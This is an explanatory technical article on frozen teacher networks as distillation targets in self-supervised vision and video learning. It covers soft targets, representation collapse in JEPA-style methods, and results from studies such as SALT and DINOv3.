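# Frozen teacher models as training targets for self-supervised learners, and how teacher errors are passed on

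## What is a frozen teacher?

A frozen teacher is a trained neural network whose outputs a second network, the student, learns to reproduce. The target is the output the student should give for a particular input. "Frozen" means that the teacher's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change while the student learns. Training a student to match a teacher's outputs or internal features is called distillation. Engineers have mostly used it to produce a small model that needs less computation than its large teacher. More recently, they have also used it to train vision models on unlabelled images and video.

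A current example is the image model that Meta's Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DINOv3*. It has 6.7 billion weights and learned from about 1.7 billion web images by self-supervised learning, which means learning without human labels, by predicting one part of the data from another. The model is an encoder, a network that turns an input into features, the vectors of numbers that represent the input inside the network (many papers call them representations or latents). For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, it produces one vector of 4,096 numbers for the whole picture and 256 more, one for each small square patch. A network of this size needs too much computation for most uses, so the team held it fixed and trained smaller students on its outputs, the smallest with 21 million weights and the largest with 0.8 billion. Because the teacher does not change, the team can run an image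 through it once and use the output to train several students at the same time, so each extra student adds only the computation for its own training.

### Three kinds of target

A target can be a label, a probability distribution or a feature vector. Each type is used with its own loss, the number that training reduces.

Labels are the simplest case. Suppose the teacher is a classifier that gives each class $c$ a probability $p_c$ for an image, and the student gives it a probability $q_c$. Keep only the teacher's top class, $\hat{y} = \arg\max_c p_c$, and train the student as if that class were the truth. Such a label is a pseudo-label, and the loss is the cross-entropy that classifiers ordinarily use with human labels:

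$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log q_{\hat{y}}$$

This loss is zero when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's class, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) averaged it equally with the same loss on the true label, and noted that the pseudo-label can change from one crop of an image to the next. If a random crop of a wide landscape cuts off a small cat in one corner, the human label is still "cat", but the teacher classifies what is left. Freezing the teacher therefore fixes how it maps inputs to labels, but doesn't give each image a fixed label.

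A pseudo-label throws away most of what the teacher computed. The alternative is to match the whole distribution, but a good classifier is often so confident that every class except one has a probability close to zero, and those tiny numbers hardly affect the loss. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, dealt with this by means of a temperature, $T$. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_c$ for each class, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

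$$p_c^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature flattens the distribution without changing the order of the classes. Teacher and student both use the high temperature during training, and the student goes back to $T = 1$ afterwards. The full loss usually mixes in the true label $y$, with a weight $\alpha$ for the teacher's share:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = (1-\alpha)\,\big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\big) + \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

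The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. Hinton and his co-authors wrote the teacher's term as a cross-entropy, which differs from KL by the entropy of the teacher's distribution. That entropy is constant when the teacher is frozen, so the student gets the same gradient either way. The gradients from soft targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between teacher and labels roughly the same when the temperature changes. Hinton and his co-authors generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher. With $\alpha = 1$, the true labels are not used.

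A small calculation with made-up logits shows what the soft version adds. The input is a picture of a BMW, and the teacher has only three classes, taken from Hinton's illustration.

| Class | Logit | Hard label | Soft target, $T=1$ | Soft target, $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.786 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.175 |
| Carrot | −4 | 0 | 0.000006 | 0.039 |

In this example, an untrained student gives each class a probability of one third. The gradient of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits is proportional to $q_c - p_c$, the student's probability minus the target. With the hard label, this difference is 0.333 for both the garbage truck and the carrot, so training lowers both scores equally. With the soft target at $T = 4$, it is 0.158 for the truck and 0.294 for the carrot. The carrot score falls nearly twice as fast, so the student already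 starts to learn from this one picture that BMWs look more like garbage trucks than like carrots. At $T = 1$ the difference between the two classes almost disappears (0.331 against 0.333), which is why a higher temperature is used.

Hinton's experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, show how useful such information is. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained on the labels without any regularization, made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, the team removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after the researchers corrected a single number, its overall bias against answering "3". Everything it had learned about threes came from the small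 probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. Pseudo-labels for those pictures would have contained almost no information about threes.

Soft targets do not always give the best results. On ImageNet, the usual benchmark for image classification, the largest of Touvron and colleagues' three students reached 81.8% accuracy with soft targets, the same as with no teacher, and 83.0% with pseudo-labels.

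Features are the natural target when there are no classes to predict, which is the usual situation in self-supervised learning. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, introduced a version in which a middle layer of the student learns to match a middle layer of the teacher. With $t(x)$ for the teacher's features and $s(x)$ for the student's, the loss is half the squared distance:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert r(s(x)) - t(x) \rVert^2$$

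The extra layer $r$ is needed because the student's vector usually has fewer coordinates than the teacher's, and it trains together with the student. Other methods use the absolute distance, which is the sum of the sizes of the gaps in the individual coordinates. Squared distance pushes each coordinate in proportion to its gap, so large gaps dominate, while absolute distance pushes every coordinate by the same amount, however large its gap.

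*Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute distance for video. The student receives a clip with some regions hidden. Another network, the predictor, takes the student's features for the visible regions and predicts the teacher's features for the hidden ones. Many world models also consist of predictors like this. A world model predicts how a scene will change, usually given the actions of an agent such as a robot.

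*Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, a 2026 paper on image generation, also uses the large DINOv3 model as a teacher in this direct way. Meta trained its own students to match that model through the more elaborate objective that had trained the teacher. The paper's student receives compressed codes of images instead of pixels, and its vectors have 1,280 numbers, which extra layers expand to the teacher's 4,096. The loss is cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. For vectors scaled to length one, the squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine, so this loss is equivalent to the squared loss with the lengths ignored.

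### What freezing changes

All of these losses measure a gap between two networks, which training could close by changing either one. Let the student's output for some image be a single number $s$, let the teacher's be $t$, and take the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-t)^2$. Its derivative is $s - t$ with respect to $s$ and $t - s$ with respect to $t$. Backpropagation, which computes how each weight affects the loss, could carry each derivative back into the corresponding network. Freezing the teacher means using only the student's derivative.

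Suppose that for one image the student outputs 2 and the teacher outputs 5, and each training step moves an output by a tenth of the gap. If the teacher is frozen, the student moves to 2.3, then to 2.57, and on towards 5, the only value at which the loss is zero. If both networks train, the student moves to 2.3 while the teacher moves to 4.7, and they meet at 3.5. The loss is zero there too, although neither network output 3.5 at first. Nothing in the loss prevents them from meeting at 3.5 for every other image as well. This failure is called collapse, and it occurs when an encoder gives all inputs the same or nearly the same features.

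Many self-supervised methods use something in between, a moving-average teacher (EMA teacher, for exponential moving average). The student's weights $\theta$ change by gradient descent, and after each step the teacher's weights $\theta'$ move a little way towards them:

$$\theta'_{\text{new}} = m\,\theta'_{\text{old}} + (1-m)\,\theta$$

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, set $m$ to 0.99 early in training, so that the influence of the student's first, inaccurate weights on the teacher would fade quickly, and to 0.999 after that. At 0.999, the teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way to the student's at each step. Within any one step, this is the same as a frozen teacher, since the gradient treats the target as a constant. Over thousands of steps, however, the targets follow the student, and an error that the student picks up can enter later targets.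 A frozen teacher has no such loop, so the student can neither degrade nor improve the targets.

Siméoni and colleagues trained the 6.7-billion-weight DINOv3 model with a moving average of its own weights as the teacher. Once the model was finished, they froze it and used it as the teacher for the smaller models. Late in the large model's own training, they also used a hybrid of the two methods, an extra teacher that stayed fixed for 10,000 steps at a time and was then updated to the current weights of the moving average.

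### Early history

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1996 the statisticians Leo Breiman and Nong Shang approximated the predictions of a whole ensemble of decision trees with one tree, which they called a "born-again" tree. Part of the attraction, according to *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018), was that people can read a single tree more easily than an ensemble. Ten years later Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil used an ensemble to label unlabelled data and trained one neural network on the result, a method they called model compression. *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination* (2021) reports that, on eight two-class problems, the network performed about as well as the ensemble and was a thousand times smaller and faster. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) brought pseudo-labels to deep learning, but its teacher was not frozen, because the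 network relabelled its unlabelled images after every update of its own weights. Training on labels that a model has itself assigned, often over several rounds, is called self-training. On MNIST with 600 labelled digits, Lee's method cut the error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee gave the pseudo-labels zero weight early on and raised it slowly, since too high a weight disturbed learning even on the labelled images. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the name "distillation" and the temperature in 2015. They also proved that at very high temperatures their method becomes equivalent to an earlier one from Caruana's group, which matched the logits by squared distance.

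### Agreement and correctness

Suppose the picture in the table was actually of a garbage truck and the teacher got it wrong. The teacher's soft targets would be the same, including 0.786 for "BMW", and so would the gradient from the teacher's term. The student would bring that term to zero by making the same mistake, because the term measures only how well the student matches the teacher. The only term in the formulas above that measures whether the student is correct is the one with the true label, weighted by $1 - \alpha$, and self-supervised students don't have that term.

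Agreement, meaning how often or how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, is only a rough guide to correctness. Suppose a teacher is right on 90 images out of 100 and a student gives the same answer as the teacher on 95 of them. The student scores 85 if all five disagreements fall on images the teacher got right, and 95 if they all fall on the teacher's mistakes and the student corrects them. For this reason, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, count agreement separately for inputs the teacher gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Features are harder to score, because a vector of 4,096 numbers is not right or wrong by itself. Researchers usually measure what features contain with a probe, a small classifier they train on the fixed features using true labels.

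The kind of mistake the teacher makes also matters. If its errors are random, a student that learns from many examples can average out much of the error. A systematic error, or bias, follows a pattern in the inputs, such as classifying every garbage truck photographed at night as a car, and more data from the same teacher repeats it. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) prove in *Residual-as-Teacher* that, in one class of models, a student that matches a biased teacher keeps a constant amount of error no matter how many examples it gets.

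## Why does a fixed target keep a self-supervised learner from collapsing?

Collapse is a particular danger for self-supervised learners, because they have no labels that would make a constant output costly. Many of them use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which works with two parts or views of the same input, such as the visible and hidden regions of an image. The predictor $g$ has to get from the student's features $s(x)$ for the visible part $x$ to the teacher's features $t(x')$ for the hidden part $x'$. With squared distance, the loss is

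$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(s(x)) - t(x') \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data.

If training can change both encoders, they can both output the same vector $c$ for every input, and the predictor can output $c$ too. The loss is then exactly zero, the lowest value a squared distance can take. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) describes the same solution in a world model, where the predictor forecasts the next features perfectly but the features contain nothing about the scene. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call this complete collapse. They distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which the features still vary but only within a few dimensions, as when all 4,096 numbers in an encoder's output rise and fall together.

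### The best prediction of a fixed target

Now freeze the teacher, and write $t$ for its output on the hidden part. A student that always predicts the same vector $k$ has the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert k - t \rVert^2 = \lVert k - \mathbb{E}[t] \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(t)$ is the sum of the variances of the target's coordinates. The best constant is the average target, and even that costs the full variance.

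To find the best prediction overall, let $\bar t(x) = \mathbb{E}[t \mid x]$ be the conditional mean, the average target over all inputs with the same visible part $x$. Split the error into two pieces, $g(s(x)) - \bar t(x)$ and $\bar t(x) - t$, and square the sum. The cross term averages to zero, because for any given $x$ the first piece is fixed and the second averages to zero. This leaves

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(s(x)) - \bar t(x) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(t \mid x)$$

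The student cannot affect the second term. It can bring the first to zero only by predicting the conditional mean, so its features must keep any information in $x$ that affects that mean.

For example, suppose the teacher outputs 10 when the hidden region contains a dog and 0 when it contains a cat, and the two are equally common. The visible region shows either a garden, where the animal is a dog 80% of the time, or a sofa, where it is a cat 80% of the time. With squared distance, the best constant prediction is 5, and its loss is 25. A student that distinguishes gardens from sofas can reduce the loss to 16 by predicting 8 for a garden and 2 for a sofa, even though the teacher never outputs either value. With absolute distance, the best prediction is the conditional median, which is 10 for a garden and 0 for a sofa.

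If training could also change the teacher, it could reduce the loss by shrinking the teacher's values. Halving the two values to 5 and 0 would cut the student's loss from 16 to 4 without improving its guess about the animal, and shrinking both to zero would cut the loss to zero. Freezing the teacher removes that option, which is why Li and colleagues describe their frozen-teacher video method as immune to collapse by design. Their claim follows from the algebra only if the conditional mean differs from one visible part to another. If the target doesn't vary, or varies in ways the student can't predict from the visible part, a constant is still the best answer.

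### A student of a random network

A fixed target does not have to come from a trained network. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*) froze a network with random weights and trained a student to predict its outputs on ImageNet. The student received one randomly cropped and recolored version of each picture, and the random network received another. A linear probe reached 18.8% accuracy on the student's features and 1.4% on the random network's features. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

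The student had clearly not collapsed, and its features were far more useful than those of the network it had learned to predict. That network had random weights, so it had learned nothing about ImageNet that the student could extract. Its outputs could not be right or wrong either, so the student had no mistakes to correct. The student's 18.8% was still not a good result, since the same set-up reached 72.5% with a teacher that improved during training.

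A student can learn better features than its random teacher even without cropping and recoloring, which force it to find what two versions of a picture have in common. Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, showed student and teacher identical images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, probe accuracy was 36.6% for a random teacher, 39.0% for the raw pixels and 52.0% for the student. The improvement disappeared when the team trained students on random noise instead of pictures, so the useful information came from the images, by way of gradient descent, and the teacher supplied only a stable task. A student with exactly the teacher's weights would have had zero loss but only the teacher's probe accuracy. The trained students reached a different minimum of the loss, so closer copying doesn't explain their better features.

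### Teachers that follow the student

If a student can end up with better features than its target, it can serve as the target for another round. Grill and colleagues built their method, BYOL, on this idea, but replaced separate rounds with a moving-average teacher. At each step, student and teacher receive different versions of the same image. A predictor, which only the student's side has, turns the student's output into a guess at the teacher's, and the loss is the squared distance between the two after scaling both to length one. An operation called stop-gradient keeps gradient descent from changing the teacher, so its weights move only through the averaging. The share $m$ of its old weights that the teacher keeps at each step matters a great deal:

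| Target network | $m$ | ImageNet probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, never updated | 1 | 18.8% |
| Moving average, slow | 0.999 | 69.8% |
| Moving average, medium (start of training) | 0.99 | 72.5% |
| Moving average, fast | 0.9 | 68.4% |
| Current copy of the student | 0 | 0.3% |

The constant solution still has zero loss in BYOL, so training must avoid it because of how the weights move. Mo and Tong (2024), in *Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, analyse this for a linear predictor. In the case of a single feature $z$, a predictor that multiplies it by $a$, and a teacher whose output is currently also $z$, the loss is $\tfrac12(az - z)^2$. If gradients flow through both sides, the derivative with respect to $z$ is $(1-a)^2 z$, and every step shrinks the feature towards zero unless $a$ is 1. With stop-gradient on the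 teacher, the derivative is $-a(1-a)z$, so the feature grows when $a$ is between 0 and 1. For $z = 2$, $a = 0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the feature to 1.95 without stop-gradient and to 2.05 with it.

The predictor is as important as the slow teacher. When Grill and colleagues removed the predictor and kept the moving average, accuracy fell to 0.2%. When they removed the moving average but let the predictor learn faster, accuracy was still 66.5%. They hypothesized that the predictor has to stay close to the conditional mean and that a slowly changing target makes this easier, but they did not prove that collapse can't happen.

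*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a condition for escaping collapse. Near the point where all features are zero, one force makes each feature grow and another makes it shrink. The feature escapes if the ratio of growth to shrinkage is above 1. In the one-feature example, the growth force is $a$ and the shrinkage force is $a^2$, so the ratio is $1/a$ and the condition is again that $a$ is below 1. In general, the ratio depends on the data, on how much of the input the mask hides and on the predictor. It doesn't depend on the speed of the moving average, which affects how quickly the features grow or vanish but not which of the two happens. The derivation assumes linear networks early in training, and the predicted boundary held up in more than 800 configurations of a JEPA for tabular data.

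In *T-JEPA*, Thimonier, De Melo Costa and colleagues (2024) trained a JEPA with stop-gradient and a moving-average teacher on Jannis, a standard tabular classification dataset. The features collapsed at the start of training and didn't recover until the team added an extra learned token to the input. The team also retrained I-JEPA, the image method from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran, Duval and colleagues, 2023). Its loss dropped almost to zero within a few iterations before training moved away from the collapsed state, so a very low loss can be a sign of collapse when the teacher is moving.

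A less visible failure occurred in models of EEG, the electrical signals that electrodes record from the scalp. In *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?*, Guetschel, El Ouahidi and colleagues (2026) trained 29 JEPAs with moving-average teachers, using a different masking pattern for each. When the mask hid all electrodes during the same stretch of time, probe scores fell from about the third pass through the data onwards. The encoder had become a lookup table that gave each electrode position its own nearly constant vector. The average vector for each electrode had grown two- to threefold, while the part that depended on the signal had shrunk by a factor of five to ten. Because the vectors differed between electrodes, the features still had plenty of variance, so the usual checks for collapse did not detect the problem.

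In the same study, the team trained another 29 models under the same masks to reconstruct the raw signal, which is a fixed target because training can't change it. These models also did poorly under the masks that ruined the JEPAs, but they didn't get worse with more training.

Moving-average teachers work in many large systems, including DINOv3. But they depend on a balance between the data, the mask and the predictor, and changing any of these can upset that balance.

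### Penalties for collapsed features

Another approach is to let both encoders train and to add a term to the loss that makes collapse expensive. Contrastive methods, which Assran and colleagues list among the older defenses, push the features of different images apart. VICReg, a method by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, works on the statistics of a whole batch instead. Its name stands for variance, invariance and covariance. The invariance term is the usual distance between two views of an image. Mo and Tong, who add VICReg to I-JEPA, write the other two for features with $d$ coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_d$ essentially as

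$$v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}\big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the square root stable. If every image gets the same features, each variance is zero and $v$ is close to its maximum of 1. If the coordinates vary but all copy one another, $v$ can be zero, but $c$ is large. The first term thus penalizes complete collapse and the second penalizes dimensional collapse.

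However, variances and covariances don't determine a distribution, so features can satisfy both terms and still have a degenerate shape. The EEG lookup table is an example, and Guetschel and colleagues found that penalties of this type didn't fix their models. Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA therefore constrains the entire distribution. Its target is the isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. They prove that this is the best choice for probes when the later tasks are unknown.

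Comparing distributions in thousands of dimensions is expensive, so LeJEPA reduces the problem to one dimension. At each training step it draws random directions, 1,024 in the recommended setting, and projects the features of the batch onto each of them. If the features form the desired Gaussian, the projections $u_1, \dots, u_N$ onto any direction follow the standard bell curve. The method checks this through the characteristic function, an average of complex waves that identifies a distribution uniquely, and penalizes the difference from the bell curve's own:

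$$T = N \int \Big|\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i\omega u_n} - e^{-\omega^2/2} \Big|^2 w(\omega)\, d\omega$$

The weight $w$ concentrates the comparison on low frequencies $\omega$, and a sum over 17 points replaces the integral. For a collapsed batch, all the $u_n$ are equal, so the average wave has size 1 at every frequency, while the bell curve's function falls off quickly, and the gap between them is the penalty for collapse. The full loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of $T$ over the directions, and Balestriero and LeCun recommend $\lambda = 0.05$. LeJEPA needs no stop-gradient, separate teacher or predictor. Their large vision transformer (ViT-H/14), trained this way on ImageNet, reached 79% with a linear probe.

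Das and Chaudhari (2026) show in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that LeJEPA's penalty doesn't achieve its Gaussian target in trained networks, partly because the prediction loss conflicts with it. They constrain the lengths and directions of the feature vectors separately, and match LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

A more serious problem is that many methods apply the penalty to the output of a projector, a small network on top of the encoder that they discard after training. *SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the encoder can collapse while the projector's output still looks healthy. At the start of training, a component that all inputs share dominates the encoder's features. The projector's normalization subtracts this component, so a penalty on the projector's output can't correct it. In experiments with LeWorldModel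 (a world model) and INTACT, five of ten random seeds led to collapse, and none did when the encoder had an additional constraint.

### Stable targets and true ones

A frozen teacher avoids these difficulties because its targets can't shrink, but it protects only the information in those targets. If the teacher in the dog-and-cat example gave both animals the value 5, the best prediction would be 5 everywhere, and training wouldn't push the student to distinguish gardens from sofas. Using the collapsed EEG encoder as a frozen teacher would fail similarly, since a predictor given the electrode's position could match nearly all of the target without using the signal. Even features that retain everything can be awkward to use. *I Act Therefore I Am* calls one such case representation mixing, in which the separate factors behind a scene remain recoverable but are spread across the same coordinates.

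The conditional-mean formula also shows why a stable target can still be wrong. Suppose the teacher systematically adds 3 to its output for every garden picture. The targets there are now 13 and 3, and the student's best prediction rises from 8 to 11, so it learns the error in full. The variance of the targets for garden pictures is still 16, and so is the loss that remains after training, so the error can't be detected from the loss. If the teacher's error is instead random, adding or subtracting 3 with equal probability, the best prediction stays at 8 but the remaining loss for garden pictures rises to 25.

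## Can a mediocre frozen teacher train a better student?

Experiments with random networks, an extreme case, showed that a student can learn better features than the ones it is trained to predict. Li and colleagues at Apple tested the limits of this effect in large video models. They made teachers that were too small, stopped too early or trained on unsuitable data, froze them, and measured how good the students became. In every case, the student's average probe score was higher than the teacher's, once by 24 points.

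### The two stages of SALT

The team calls its method SALT, short for Static-teacher Asymmetric Latent Training. It cuts each 16-frame clip into 1,568 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep.

In stage 1, the teacher learns to fill in missing pixels without using labels. A mask hides about 90% of the patches, the teacher encodes the rest, and the loss compares the reconstructed pixels with the real ones. The masked blocks cover the same area in every frame, so the teacher can't fill a gap by copying from a neighbouring frame.

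In stage 2, the teacher's weights stay fixed. The teacher receives the whole clip and produces a vector for each patch, usually of 1,024 numbers. The student receives only the visible part of the clip, about a tenth of it. A predictor with 22 million weights then predicts the teacher's vectors for the hidden patches, and the loss is the absolute distance between the predictions and those vectors.

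The idea of predicting a fixed network's outputs for hidden regions predates SALT by a few years. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* that BEiT, an image model from 2022, took its targets from a fixed tokenizer. The method most similar to SALT is masked video distillation (MVD), from 2023. It trained one teacher on images and one on video, both by pixel reconstruction, and used their features as targets for a smaller student. Unmasked Teacher, from the same year, took its targets from a vision-language model trained on pictures paired with text. According to Li and colleagues, such methods usually relied on strong teachers and often needed fine-tuning, or further training of the student on labelled data. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, the teacher was never larger than the student. They kept the student's weights fixed in all tests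 and trained only a probe, so the scores depend more directly on what the student had learned from its teacher.

### Comparison with V-JEPA 2

The main baseline was V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that uses the same kind of loss with a moving-average teacher. The table gives probe accuracy on two standard benchmarks. Recognizing the 174 classes in Something-Something-v2 depends on how things move, while recognizing the 400 human actions in Kinetics-400 depends more on appearance. Compute is in units of $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and includes training SALT's teacher, which in every row was a ViT-L with 0.3 billion weights.

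| Model | Weights | Training set | Something-Something-v2 | Kinetics-400 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L | 0.3 billion | 22 million | 73.7% | 85.1% | 1.9 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L | 0.3 billion | 3.6 million | 68.2% | 83.8% | 1.4 |
| SALT ViT-L | 0.3 billion | 3.6 million | 74.9% | 85.4% | 1.2 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-H | 0.6 billion | 22 million | 74.0% | 85.3% | 3.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-H | 0.6 billion | 3.6 million | 73.4% | 84.6% | 2.6 |
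| SALT ViT-H | 0.6 billion | 3.6 million | 75.4% | 86.0% | 1.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-g | 1 billion | 22 million | 75.3% | 86.6% | 5.3 |
| SALT ViT-g | 1 billion | 3.6 million | 76.2% | 86.8% | 1.9 |
| SALT ViT-G | 1.8 billion | 3.6 million | 76.1% | 87.2% | 2.6 |

In the fairest comparison, where models have the same 3.6 million training clips, resolution and total number of training steps, SALT's ViT-L leads by 6.7 points on Something-Something-v2 (74.9 against 68.2). It leads the V-JEPA 2 model that Meta trained on six times as much data by only 1.2 points, but that gap is weaker evidence about frozen teachers because the two models' data and resolution differ.

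Even the 6.7 points probably overstate the advantage. The scores in the table combine several clips from each test video. With a single clip, SALT scores 71.3% and V-JEPA 2 scores 68.4%, a gap of 2.9 points. Using several clips raised the score of every other model in the table by roughly three to four and a half points, but slightly lowered that of the V-JEPA 2 ViT-L trained on the smaller set. For ViT-H, the gap is 2.0 points with several clips and 3.7 with one. Averaged over six benchmarks, SALT led by 6.2 points for the small ViT-B, 2.3 for ViT-L and 2.4 for ViT-H. Two to four points is therefore a reasonable estimate for the larger models.

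SALT's best result on Kinetics-400 is 87.2%, below the 88.5% of Meta's Perception Encoder. The study also doesn't compare SALT with V-JEPA 2.1, a 2026 successor to V-JEPA 2 that *LeVJEPA* (2026) cites.

SALT saves compute mostly on the teacher. A moving-average teacher has to be as large as its student, and it processes the whole clip at every step, while the student processes only the visible part. By the formula Li and colleagues use, the teacher's passes account for about half of the compute for V-JEPA 2's ViT-L and nearly 60% for its ViT-g. SALT can use a frozen ViT-L to teach a ViT-g, so its compute grows much more slowly with the size of the student. At equal data and resolution, SALT uses about 14% less compute for ViT-L and 42% less for ViT-H. The savings are larger against the original V-JEPA 2 models, partly because SALT uses a lower resolution. They are smaller in GPU time, which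 the team estimated from short runs. SALT's ViT-g needs 64% fewer operations than V-JEPA 2's but only 44% fewer GPU-hours (10,476 against 18,708).

### Weaker and stronger teachers

The team changed one property of the teacher at a time to find out how good a teacher has to be. In the next table, the student is always a ViT-L that learns from all 3.6 million clips, and teacher and student each train for 80,000 steps. The scores are averages over four benchmarks. V-JEPA 2 scored 74.9 with the same total number of steps.

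| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ViT-L, block masks, all clips) | 72.5 | 77.4 |
| Smaller: ViT-B | 67.4 | 76.5 |
| Larger: ViT-H | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| Larger: ViT-G | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Trained on Kinetics clips only | 72.3 | 77.4 |
| Trained on Something-Something-v2 only | 62.8 | 75.5 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs only | 59.8 | 74.9 |
| Scattered masks instead of blocks | 70.7 | 76.9 |
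| Causal masks (later frames from earlier ones) | 49.5 | 73.7 |

The teachers' scores differ by almost 26 points, but the students' differ by less than four. In this table, students improve with their teachers up to a teacher score of about 72 and hardly at all after that. Larger teachers therefore brought almost no benefit. A ViT-G student did best with a ViT-L teacher, scoring 79.0 against 78.7 with the larger ViT-H. Li and colleagues also describe the ViT-L teacher as the best for the ViT-L student, although their table shows that student scoring 0.2 points higher with the ViT-G teacher. That difference means little because they give no error ranges, and even if it is real, it is a small gain for a teacher with six times as many weights.

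A bad enough teacher can still cancel the advantage of freezing the teacher. The student of the causally masked teacher scored lower than V-JEPA 2, and the student of the ImageNet teacher only equalled it.

The ImageNet teacher is the most informative case because it had learned only from still pictures. Its own probe scored 39.3% on Something-Something-v2, while its student scored 66.5%, so the student had learned a great deal about motion from this teacher's targets. It was still 4.4 points behind the standard teacher's student. On ImageNet, the teacher scored 80.6% and the student 79.1%, the only benchmark result in these experiments where a student did worse than its teacher. That 79.1% was nevertheless the best ImageNet score of any student in the table. The student therefore shared the teacher's strength on still images and its weakness on motion, but to a much lesser degree.

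The team also varied how a fixed number of steps was split between a ViT-L teacher and a ViT-L student. With 240,000 steps in total, the best two-stage split gave the teacher 40,000 and the student 200,000, and the student scored 78.2. Giving the teacher 80,000 steps raised its own score from 70.4 to 72.5 but lowered the student's to 77.9. When the teacher got only 20,000 steps, the student scored 77.7. The best split also gave the teacher 40,000 steps when the total was 120,000 or 160,000. V-JEPA 2 scored between 74.4 and 74.9 for all three totals, so longer training didn't help it much. A three-stage run, in which the first student became the teacher of a second, scored 78.6, slightly better than any two-stage run.

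### Choosing a student and choosing a teacher

Training loss is a poor guide to a student's quality when the teacher changes during training, but freezing the teacher makes it more useful. Among students of the frozen teacher trained for 80,000 steps, training loss predicted accuracy on Something-Something-v2 with an $R^2$ of 0.951, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit. The $R^2$ was 0.972 for the teacher trained for 40,000 steps and 0.984 for the one trained for 20,000.

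The loss indicates how accurate a student is only when comparing students of the same teacher. Losses were around 0.29 with one teacher and around 0.46 with another, although the two groups of students covered about the same range of accuracy. A teacher with more predictable features gives a lower loss, whether or not those features are good.

Choosing the teacher is harder. Neither the teacher's own pixel loss nor the rank of its features, an estimate of how many independent dimensions they use, predicted how good its students would be. Li and colleagues say they can't fully explain what makes a good teacher or why a third stage helps. They mention the idea that less variable targets produce better students, but leave it for later work. They also found that scores stopped rising with the largest students, and suspect that 3.6 million clips were too few.

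### Other tests of frozen targets

Xie and Alanwar's comparison of student and teacher is smaller but cleaner, because both models had the same architecture and trained on the same images. They trained an I-JEPA model on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and then froze its moving-average encoder, whose features gave 61.4% accuracy with a linear probe. New students trained with this frozen teacher reached 68.8% when the mask hid large blocks and 67.3% when it hid scattered patches.

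With a moving teacher, the same two masks gave 61.2% and 42.1%. Xie and Alanwar think this happens because every scattered patch has visible neighbours, so a network can guess much of its content by simple interpolation. A student that relies on this shortcut passes it on to its moving-average teacher, whose targets then become easier to predict in the same way. A frozen teacher doesn't change with the student, so its targets can't become easier like this. The experiment used two runs per mask and only one teacher, which already had fairly high-level features. Xie and Alanwar leave open whether a teacher with cruder features would bring the shortcut back.

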